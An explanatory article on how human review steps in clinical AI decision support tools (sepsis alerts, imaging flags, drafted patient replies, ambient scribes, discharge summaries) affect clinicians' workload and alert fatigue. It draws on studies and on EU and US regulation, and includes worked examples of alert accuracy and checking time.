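# How review steps in clinical AI decision support affect clinicians' workload, use of the tools and decisions

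## Clinical AI decision support and the points where a person reviews it

AI decision support is software that uses a trained model to give a clinician a risk score, an image finding, a draft or advice about a particular patient. Computers have helped with clinical judgements since the 1980s, when the programs followed "if-then" rules that experts had supplied. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper on how these tools affect British clinicians, describes the shift since then from such rules to models that learn from data.

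A person usually reviews the output of a clinical AI tool before it affects a patient's care. A review step is a point in the workflow where someone must accept, change or reject that output. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter" for the software's output. The agency adds that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The work a review step adds and the errors it catches depend on the tool and on where the step falls in the day's work.

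### Four kinds of tool

Some tools predict whether a ward patient will deteriorate or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by recalculating a risk score from vital signs and blood results. For example, if a man's heart rate climbs and his blood pressure falls two days after bowel surgery, his score may cross a threshold and trigger an alert on a doctor's screen. The doctor has not asked for the alert and is probably doing something else when it appears.

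Other tools analyze medical images. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, uses a head CT as an example. The program highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of bleeding in the brain. A radiologist or emergency clinician then looks at the flag, interprets the images and decides what to do. The reviewer has the same images the program analyzed, on the same screen, and would normally have looked at them anyway.

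A third group of tools drafts text. For example, when a patient asks through the clinic's website whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, a language model drafts a reply from the question and the medical record, and the doctor edits and sends it. Summaries of long hospital stays work similarly. A draft has no effect until somebody sends or signs it, but checking it properly means comparing each statement with the record and noticing what the model left out. Omissions are harder to catch.

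Finally, a language model can comment on a consultation during the visit. Suppose a clinical officer (a clinician who diagnoses and prescribes but is not a doctor) enters the history, diagnosis and prescription for a feverish child. The model reads the note and warns that the dose looks too high for the child's weight. The clinician has already made a decision, so the model's output is a second opinion.

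What a clinician has to review depends on how a decision-support tool is used, even if the underlying model is the same. Lawton and colleagues built six versions of a mock tool and had practising clinicians use them in simulated consultations with actors as patients. The decisions were whether to move a person with diabetes to insulin and whether to advise a caesarean section. In the arrangement they describe as most common, the tool recommends a course of action, and the clinician decides whether to follow it after talking with the patient. Their project also covered tools that only present information, and tools that deal with the patient outside the consulting room and leave the clinician to approve or veto the result later.

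### One sepsis alert, stage by stage

Return to the man on the surgical ward, and suppose that the alert reaches the night doctor at ten past two.

The clinician has to leave the task in hand to open the alert. She reads a score, perhaps with the measurements that raised it. Then she checks the record, and probably the patient, to see whether his heart rate was already high that afternoon and whether he is in pain or bleeding, either of which could produce the same numbers. This is the core of what researchers call verification work, which means checking an output against the patient, the record or the image and documenting the response. She may then follow the alert, take blood cultures and start antibiotics, or she may override it, that is, choose not to follow it. An override can be right or wrong, and she often cannot know which at the time. Last, she documents what she did and why.

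A hospital could add a second check at several points in this sequence. A nurse in a monitoring room could screen alerts and pass on only those that seem real. This would spare the night doctor some interruptions, but the nurse might dismiss a true alarm. A senior colleague could confirm the doctor's decision before it takes effect, but this would take up two people's time and delay treatment if she was right. Or a colleague could review a sample of last week's alerts and overrides. That would be too late to help the man on the ward, but it may show that the alert threshold is set too high or too low.

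### How often the alert is right

The accuracy of the alerts partly determines whether each of these checks is worth making. Three measures describe that accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct.

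Imagine 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and a tool that raises at most one alert for each patient:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90%. But the positive predictive value is only 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so if a doctor opens every alert, about seven in ten will be false alarms.

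The gap arises because patients without sepsis so outnumber those with it that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a unit where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. When a vendor quotes only sensitivity and specificity, a hospital can't tell from those figures alone how many false alarms its staff will have to check.

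A hospital can raise the threshold. Suppose that on the original wards the tool now flags 30 of the 50 septic patients and 30 of the other 950. Alerts drop from 135 to 60 and half of them are correct, but the tool now misses 20 septic patients instead of 10. Reviewing alerts can remove false alarms but cannot find the missed patients, because there is no alert to review. Finding them depends on someone noticing them during ordinary care, or on a check that also samples patients without alerts.

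### Placing the reviewer

Reviewer placement covers three choices: when in the workflow a person looks, which person it is, and which cases that person sees.

Timing can vary in finer ways than before or after treatment. A radiologist can see the program's marks before forming a view of the scan, or only after writing down her own reading. A clinical officer can get the model's comment while the patient is still in the room, or after the patient has gone home with the prescription.

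The reviewer is usually the treating clinician, meaning the doctor, nurse or clinical officer responsible for the patient at that moment. An intermediate reviewer, such as the nurse in the monitoring room, is someone outside the treating team who screens the tool's outputs before the team sees them.

Review can cover every output, very few, or anything in between. Selective review sends only some outputs to a person, or sends some to more people than others. For example, a hospital might ask for a second reader only when the radiologist and the program disagree, or send the monitoring nurse only the scores near the threshold.

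These choices constrain one another. A check that must happen before antibiotics start needs someone on duty, which limits who can do it and for how many patients, whereas an audit can wait for the most senior person in the department and cover one case in twenty. Gaube and colleagues allow for these differences by defining human oversight as a deliberate activity, often shared by several people, of monitoring a system and intervening when there is reason to. One person may watch single outputs, a specialist may take the borderline cases, and developers may follow the system's behaviour over months. In their head-CT example, the front-line radiologist handles the flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs. Only some of these people review individual outputs before anyone acts on them.

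### What the rules require

The law leaves much of this open. Most discussions of medical AI mention "human oversight", but the official texts require less than that phrase suggests, or at least something different.

In the European Union, the central provision on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The oversight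 measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The article does not require a person to approve every output of a clinical tool. It does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

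The hospital has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. It may organise its own staff for this. It must also follow the supplier's instructions for use, which is one way a clinician's approval could still become compulsory. If the instructions call for a clinician to confirm each finding, the hospital has to arrange for that.

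None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and changed their start dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most clinical AI is in the later group. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device automatically counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, and that the great majority of AI devices need this assessment. Software that only drafts routine messages may not be a medical device, in which case this rule would not make it high-risk.

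The 2028 date may not hold for medicine either. In a separate reform of device law, the European Commission has proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, would no longer apply directly. TÜV-Verband, a German testing association, opposes the move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* and says it is unclear how far the Commission would restore those requirements through later legislation. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing overlapping requirements on 3 December 2026, though its position is not yet law. The committee also asked for rules on how health institutions document and oversee high-risk devices.

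In the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis for software's recommendations helps determine whether the software is regulated as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the current guidance on which software qualifies. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. The fourth, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional does not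 rely primarily on them. To support this review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

This condition applies to the product and concerns what a clinician could check. It does not require her to check anything or a hospital to staff a review step. Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but as a regulated device. The head-CT program almost certainly falls into this category, since image analysis pushes software towards device status, according to the training provider CITI Program. The sepsis alert's status is less clear. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent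 review is possible. An alert that calls for antibiotics within the hour leaves little time for that review.

The World Health Organization's guidance is advisory. Lawton and colleagues cite its 2021 document on the ethics and governance of AI for health as one of the endorsements of AI that supports clinicians over AI that replaces them. That preference does not specify who should review which output, or when.

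Professional responsibility probably does more than any of these texts to make a clinician the final reviewer. In the British simulations, both clinicians and patient actors assumed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues worry that companies will exploit this by adding a clinician as the last checkpoint, making the clinician a "liability sink" who takes the blame for other people's earlier choices. Gaube and colleagues are also concerned that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A court might divide the blame differently from how the simulation participants expected, but doctors who expect to be held responsible for the outcome have a reason to check a sepsis alert even where no statute requires it.

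## How much work a review step adds

Dealing with an alert can take a clinician much longer than the seconds needed to open it, mostly because of verification work, the checking and documenting that follow. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an essay on hospital management, gives the example of an alert about a patient whose condition is already clear to the clinician. She must still check the data behind the alert, acknowledge it and record whether she agrees, which adds documentation to a judgement she had already made.

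A review step's workload includes only the effort it adds. Reading a patient's message doesn't count, because a doctor has to read it before answering, with or without an AI-drafted reply.

Researchers have mostly measured the effort of review in minutes or as task load, which is how demanding clinicians say the work is. The minutes usually come from audit logs, the time-stamped records of clicks in a hospital's record system. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss work done away from the screen. Task load is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Several clinical studies use a four-item version for physicians. Neither measure captures the work that a tool shifts to someone else, because researchers time and question only the people who use the tool.

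These measures can disagree, and none measures checking separately. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used validated questionnaires on workload or burnout. None of the studies measured the burden of verification with a validated instrument. They report the time or load for a whole task, including checking, so readers have to infer how much the checking added.

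### The break-even rule

Suppose checking an output takes *r* seconds and using it saves *s* seconds compared with doing the job unaided. A clinician who checks *n* outputs and uses a share *u* of them spends *nr* seconds checking and saves *nus* seconds. She saves time overall only if *u* is greater than *r/s*.

In a hypothetical clinic, a language model drafts replies to 100 patient messages. The doctor takes 30 seconds to check each draft against the message and the record, or 50 minutes in total. She finds 20 drafts good enough to use, and each saves her 90 seconds after any corrections, or 30 minutes in total. Overall, the drafts add 20 minutes to her work. She would break even if she used one in three of them (30/90).

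She could also lower *r* by reading less carefully. At 10 seconds a draft, the break-even share falls to one in nine. This would look like an improvement in the clinic's logs, even if she was now missing errors that she used to catch.

Now the clinic adds a second reviewer, who also needs 30 seconds per draft. It could ask a colleague to read only the 20 drafts that the doctor wants to send, or ask a nurse to screen all 100 beforehand and pass on the 40 that look usable. In minutes:

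| | Doctor's checking | Second person's checking | Time saved by used drafts | Net for the doctor | Net for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 50 | 0 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| Colleague reads the 20 chosen drafts | 50 | 10 | 30 | −20 | −30 |
| Nurse screens all 100 and passes on 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 | +10 | −40 |

With the colleague, each used draft saves the clinic only 60 seconds, and the break-even share rises to one in two. With the nurse, the doctor gains ten minutes, but the clinic gets its worst result. The doctor would probably say that the tool had started to work, and a researcher who timed only the doctor would report a saving. But the clinic could not break even, because checking takes 70 minutes and using all 40 drafts would save only 60. The clinic might still choose this arrangement, because a nurse's hour costs less than a doctor's and a second reader may catch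 errors.

Alerts are meant to catch patients the staff would otherwise miss, rather than to save time, so the rule for judging them has to change. On the imaginary wards with 1,000 patients, the sepsis tool raised 135 alerts, of which 40 were correct. If each alert takes four minutes to check, the staff spend nine hours in total, or 13.5 minutes for every patient the tool correctly flagged. In the unit where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, they spend almost 54 minutes per correct alert. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the correctly flagged patients the staff would have recognised anyway.

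### Drafted replies to patients

Two American health systems, Stanford Health Care and UC San Diego Health, published early tests of drafted replies in 2024. Both had connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to their record systems.

At Stanford, 162 clinicians had access to AI-drafted replies for five weeks in 2023. They could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and on average they chose the draft 20% of the time. Primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while primary care physicians and advanced practice providers used 15%. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital workflows, points out that reading, writing and total reply time did not change. Yet task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 on a 100-point scale, according to Gong and colleagues. The study had no control group, and the task-load figures come from the 73 clinicians, fewer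 than half, who answered the questionnaire both before and after.

If clinicians use 20% of drafts, each draft they use has to save five times as long as it takes to check one for them to break even on time. The Stanford drafts may have saved that much, or clinicians may have only glanced at most of them, in which case the checking time, *r*, was only a few seconds.

A UC San Diego study of 10,679 replies compared 25 physicians who got AI drafts immediately, 27 who got them later and 70 who did not get them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest. These results are less favourable to the drafts than those from Stanford's before-and-after comparison,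 and they are better evidence about time because the study had a comparison group.

Drafts may not save time even if clinicians come to trust them and use them more than they did in these pilots. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study in a hospital that does not work in English, clinicians chose the draft as a template for 58% of messages, nearly three times the Stanford rate. They finished writing sooner when they kept a substantial part of a draft, but they took longer between opening a message and starting to answer it, and their total time in the inbox was about the same. By the break-even rule, the extra reading per message took a little over half the time that each used draft saved.

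Another pilot did save time, mostly for support staff. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that staff used 38% of draft replies and answered 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds per reply, but clinicians saved only three. At that rate, a clinician who answers 30 messages a day would save a minute and a half. These averages do not show why the savings differed. Support staff may handle simpler messages or feel less need to check a draft against the whole record.

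*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all of them edited a draft before sending it. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt less burdened.

### Scribes that write the visit note

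An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note from it. A note is usually longer than a reply to a message, and the clinician has to write one for every visit, so usable drafts of notes can save more writing than drafted replies can.

The University of California, Los Angeles ran a randomized trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, one group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a competing product, Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Compared with the third group, the Nabla physicians cut the time they spent in notes by 9.5%. The DAX physicians cut theirs by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

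DAX, which had no measurable time saving, produced the clearer drop in task load. On a scale from 0 to 400, task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and by 31.7 with Nabla, relative to usual care. The 95% confidence interval for Nabla ran from a fall of 63.8 points to a rise of 0.4, so it just includes no effect. The two drops are too close for the trial to rank them, and the researchers treat the questionnaire results as secondary findings that need larger trials. Physicians used either scribe in only about a third of visits, which will have diluted any effect. They also reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so they could not safely have stopped checking.

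Other studies of scribes have found time savings more consistently than the studies of message drafts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a randomized trial in which clinicians started using a scribe at staggered dates. Note time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) for every eight hours with patients. The largest comparison followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They may have spent some of the saved time elsewhere in the system, though the margins of error overlap. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where one of the lead researchers works, says further studies could determine whether clinicians now spend more time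 on other activities.

### Discharge summaries and the savings doctors thought they had made

A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for the doctors who will look after the patient next. In August 2025, a 24-bed Stanford unit began a ten-week pilot of a tool that drafted these summaries. The tool wrote the drafts every night and emailed them in the morning to the unit's 11 physicians, who could ignore them.

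Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that nearly a third of clinicians put the saving above 15 minutes. But according to the logs, a summary took only about 11 minutes before the pilot. Two of the seven physicians with earlier logs to compare became slower.

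Part of this gap may arise because the logs time only the work inside the discharge summary. A doctor who meets a patient shortly before discharge has to read days of notes before writing anything, and the logs would miss any time a draft saved on that reading. April Liang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that the drafts helped her most with such patients, when the stay had been long and complicated, though she also said that she "didn't save too much time".

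The drafts needed checking. Physicians gave feedback on 100 of them and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two, although they judged that 88 had no potential for harm. One draft recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drugs were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that this omission posed no risk, but a doctor could have spotted it only by knowing the patient or opening the record.

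The physicians limited the work of checking by choosing which drafts to read. The tool wrote a new draft each night, producing 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used a draft in 57% of discharges. Fewer than one in five drafts therefore ended up in a finished summary. Requiring a doctor to approve every nightly draft would have more than tripled the number of checks without producing more summaries.

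Clinicians misjudged their time savings in other studies too. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed physicians saving an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most reported in a survey that they saved hours a week outside clinic. The comparison is rough because the survey covered everyone in the pilot, while the logs covered only the heavy users. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that users of generative AI estimated it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users.

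Managers who set staffing by doctors' own estimates of the time saved could increase their workload. A doctor who writes five summaries a day may believe that she saves 50 minutes, when the saving based on the logs is at most 15. If the hospital gives her two more patients because of her estimate, she ends up with more work than before the tool arrived. According to TechTarget, the Stanford researchers raise a similar concern, that higher demands could cancel out the fall in burnout.

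### When a tool removes no task

Modi's essay makes the fullest case that AI adds to clinicians' work. She argues that hospitals tend to add a new tool to the existing workflow without removing any tasks. Clinicians then have to check and acknowledge each output, and often have to explain why if they disagree with it. Newer models update their risk scores continuously, so they raise more alerts than the old rule-based systems did, and tools from different vendors may send overlapping or conflicting alerts. Hospitals then track how often clinicians override the advice, which can create more documentation. If the tool does raise efficiency, the organisation may use the gain to treat more patients and none of it to improve staffing. Modi concludes that burnout in these conditions results from how managers have designed the work. She wants them to map the workflow before they install a tool,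 remove tasks the tool makes unnecessary, and let clinicians override advice without extra paperwork.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for the link with burnout is thin as she presents it. She relies on a 2022 article by McDonald and colleagues in a medical informatics journal for the claim that more alerts bring more exhaustion even when the alerts become more accurate, but she gives no sample size or effect size. Such a link could also arise because the busiest units have both the most alerts and the most tired staff. She also claims that burnout scores rose after hospitals introduced AI documentation and decision-support tools, even where time per note fell, citing the same article and a 2020 article by Lin and colleagues. Judging by their titles, McDonald's article is about decision-support alerts and Lin's is about clinicians' trust and automation bias, so neither is an obvious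 source for how documentation tools affect burnout.

By contrast, Gong and colleagues pooled three studies with 502 clinicians and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved after clinicians began using AI documentation scribes. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Most of the clinicians were volunteers and early adopters, and the range of effects expected in a new hospital includes no benefit.

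But Modi's claim applies only to tools that are introduced without removing an existing task. A scribe removes the task of writing a first draft, but a sepsis alert doesn't remove any task. In one of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed, 40 clinicians and nurses in a paediatric emergency department used an AI sepsis alert, and their task load rose from 43 to 57 points out of 100. In another, German radiologists began using software that marks suspect areas on prostate scans. They still had to read the whole scan, and they also had to consider the marks. Their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, with no significant change in task load.

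The same condition would explain why some decision support reduces workload. In an Australian simulation, doctors and nurses managing severe bleeding rated their task load at 64.5 with a paper transfusion guide and 57.1 with a computerised version that replaced it.

A tool for searching patient records at Duke University is the clearest case in which time and task load fell together. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 staff each work through ten realistic cases, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists, five with the tool and five with the record system alone. With the tool, average time fell from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes and perceived workload also fell. Senior physicians who did not know which method had produced each answer rated the quality as no worse with the tool. The researchers told participants to verify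 their work, so the shorter time already includes checking. The tool's links from every claim to its source passage probably helped, because they lower *r* without requiring less careful reading. The saving on a ward may be smaller, because Duke built the tool it was testing and structured cases are tidier than a working day.

These are single studies, several of them small, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on alerts and imaging as very low. Still, the pattern fits Modi's condition better than her broader claim about documentation.

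### Lighter work that takes as long

In the Stanford message pilot and the DAX group at UCLA, task load fell but time did not. In the Stanford discharge pilot, exhaustion scores fell but average task load did not change significantly. TechTarget reports that three of the ten physicians who answered that pilot's survey had a higher load.

The researchers in the discharge study think revising a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch. At the end of a shift, correcting a draft may well be easier than writing for the same length of time. Physicians may also spend the time they save on the text itself. The UC San Diego physicians sent longer replies in the same time, which may have benefited their patients, though longer replies are not necessarily better.

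Another possible explanation is that clinicians who had just received a tool they wanted answered the questionnaires more favorably, since none of them could be blinded to whether they had it. Randomization at UCLA balanced the groups but could not remove this effect, and at Stanford the clinicians who answered both times may have been the ones who liked the drafts. I expect such bias accounts for some of the fall in task load, but none of these studies can show how much.

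Some of the effort saved may also have been useful. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that clinicians organise information and work out diagnoses by writing notes. A doctor who only corrects a note may find the job easier partly because she has done less of that thinking.

### Work passed to someone else

Long before language models, hospitals cut doctors' documentation time by hiring scribes to type for them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a scribe programme at two emergency departments that reduced the time spent documenting by 36%. The total work did not fall by 36%, because the paid scribes took over some of it. When software shifts work to other people, the shift is harder to see because they may not know that a tool created the extra work.

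Some of the review work falls to a supervisor. In an eye hospital at the University Medical Center Freiburg, software suggested text for the conclusions of discharge letters, and a senior physician checked the letters. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the clinicians wrote and how many revisions each letter needed after the senior physician's check. Most of the other studies timed only the person writing.

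Some of the work falls to people who never see the draft. Preston and colleagues describe how a scribe could turn a tentative remark into a definite plan. Suppose a doctor says that a referral to a cardiologist might be worth considering if the pain returns, and the note records a referral. The doctor checks the note after six similar consultations and thinks it looks right. A week later, a secretary finds the referral in the note but no matching order. Because the secretary wasn't in the room, she has to telephone the doctor, who may no longer remember. Preston and colleagues argue that this could happen but have not measured how often it does. To measure it, a hospital would have to time the secretary's work as well as the doctor's.

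## Alert fatigue, and why a more accurate model may not cure it

Clinicians can also cut the work of checking by paying less attention, and when alerts are frequent they may do so without deciding to. Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' attention to alerts, caused by receiving many of them or many of little use. It is dangerous because it affects correct alerts as well as false ones. A nurse who has closed eleven false sepsis alerts since midnight may close the twelfth just as quickly, even if that patient has sepsis.

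Some clinicians also dismiss alerts because they distrust the tool, not because they are fatigued. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, lists frequent false alarms, low perceived precision and algorithms that staff cannot inspect among the reasons for distrust. A distrustful doctor may read every alert closely and disbelieve it, whereas fatigue can lead doctors to leave alerts unread even when they think well of the tool. In an interview for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts, because they were ineffective and staff did not rely on them.

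Clinicians are right to dismiss other alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined sepsis alerts in the paediatric intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital. Routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of them, and alerts often arrived after staff had already identified severe sepsis. A nurse who correctly dismissed one of these alerts may still have been paying attention.

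### Why the override rate cannot separate them

Researchers and hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier review that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, but they add that many of these overrides are justified.

Suppose three wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, ten of them correct, and the doctors on each ward override 90. On the first ward, the doctors check every alert and follow the ten correct ones. On the second, they distrust the model and follow only the ten alerts for patients they already suspected had sepsis, six of whom have it. On the third, tired doctors close 90 alerts unread and follow the ten they happen to open, one of which is correct. The override rate is 90% on all three wards, but the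 doctors override no correct alerts on the first ward, four on the second and nine on the third.

Telling these wards apart requires judging whether each override was right. Ancker and colleagues describe a small study of drug interaction warnings in which experts read the charts and decided which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This association is better evidence of fatigue than an override rate, because it connects the volume of unimportant alerts with mistakes about important ones.

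### Overload and desensitization

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. Under *overload*, a clinician receives more information than she has the time or mental capacity to sort, so she can't pick out the alerts that matter. Under *desensitization*, repetition dulls her response to an alert, even if she could easily handle the number she gets.

If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they receive more per visit, when their patients are more complicated and when more of the alerts are useless. They would be no more likely to accept a new alert than an old one, and the remedy would be to send fewer alerts. If desensitization is the cause, clinicians should respond most to a new alert soon after its launch and less as time passes. In that case, a hospital could retire old alerts or change how they look.

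Ancker and colleagues tested both predictions using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a diabetes test that was due. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of them. A clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder she received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per clinician made no detectable difference.

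A 30% drop in acceptance is large enough to make an extra reminder counterproductive. At three reminders a visit and 20% acceptance, both close to the study's medians, a clinician accepts 60 reminders in 100 visits. If a fourth reminder per visit cut acceptance to 14%, she would accept 56, despite having 100 more to deal with.

But this calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. The study was observational, comparing clinicians who received different average numbers of reminders. Those with more reminders may have received more that were inappropriate for their patients, which the researchers could not check across more than a million alerts. Contrary to what simple overload would predict, clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as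 how many drugs they took, explains this result.

Their test of desensitization was weaker because only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of these, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But in an earlier study they cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

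A larger study of repetition, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), followed 1,152 hospital physicians in Singapore from the day their record system introduced an alert asking whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert appeared each time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter removed or gave a reason for keeping it. Physicians dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts, and 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. Average handling time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth. The more consistently physicians had dismissed the alert before, the more likely they were to dismiss it again.

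Wang and colleagues interpret this as habit. A physician who has read the same text 20 times doesn't need to read it again, so some of the speed is harmless. A visiting specialist may also reasonably leave the catheter to the ward team. But the alert fired more than 30 times per patient on average, even though giving a reason once would have stopped it for that patient. Many physicians apparently dismissed it without considering how to stop it from recurring.

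The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance month by month, so they could have missed a change during a clinician's first few dozen exposures. Wang and colleagues measured time in seconds as well as responses, and their alert recurred far more often than an annual vaccination reminder. Overload and habit could both affect clinicians in the same hospital.

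Both studies concerned alerts that follow fixed rules. Their results may not transfer to alerts from a trained model, for which no comparable test appears to exist. A sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can trigger repeat alerts much more often than a vaccination reminder system, which should strengthen both mechanisms. But a rising score carries new information, unlike most repeated reminders.

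*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes the closest evidence on AI alerts, a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians said an alert had changed what they did for the patient. This suggests that many alerts added little, but the survey can't show whether clinicians paid less attention to alerts over time.

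### A sepsis alert for 10,000 admissions

An invented hospital admits 10,000 patients, 500 of whom develop sepsis. Its model raises at most one alert per patient, and each alert takes three minutes to review. The hospital can set a low or a high alert threshold. The last column shows a better model, with the sensitivity of the low threshold and the specificity of the high one.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Better model |
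|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| False alerts | 1,425 | 475 | 475 |
| All alerts | 1,825 | 775 | 875 |
| Share correct | 22% | 39% | 46% |
| Hours of review | 91 | 39 | 44 |
| Septic patients missed | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Raising the threshold saves staff 52 hours of review but misses 100 more septic patients. The low threshold therefore requires about half an hour of extra review for each additional septic patient it flags, which most hospitals would probably accept.

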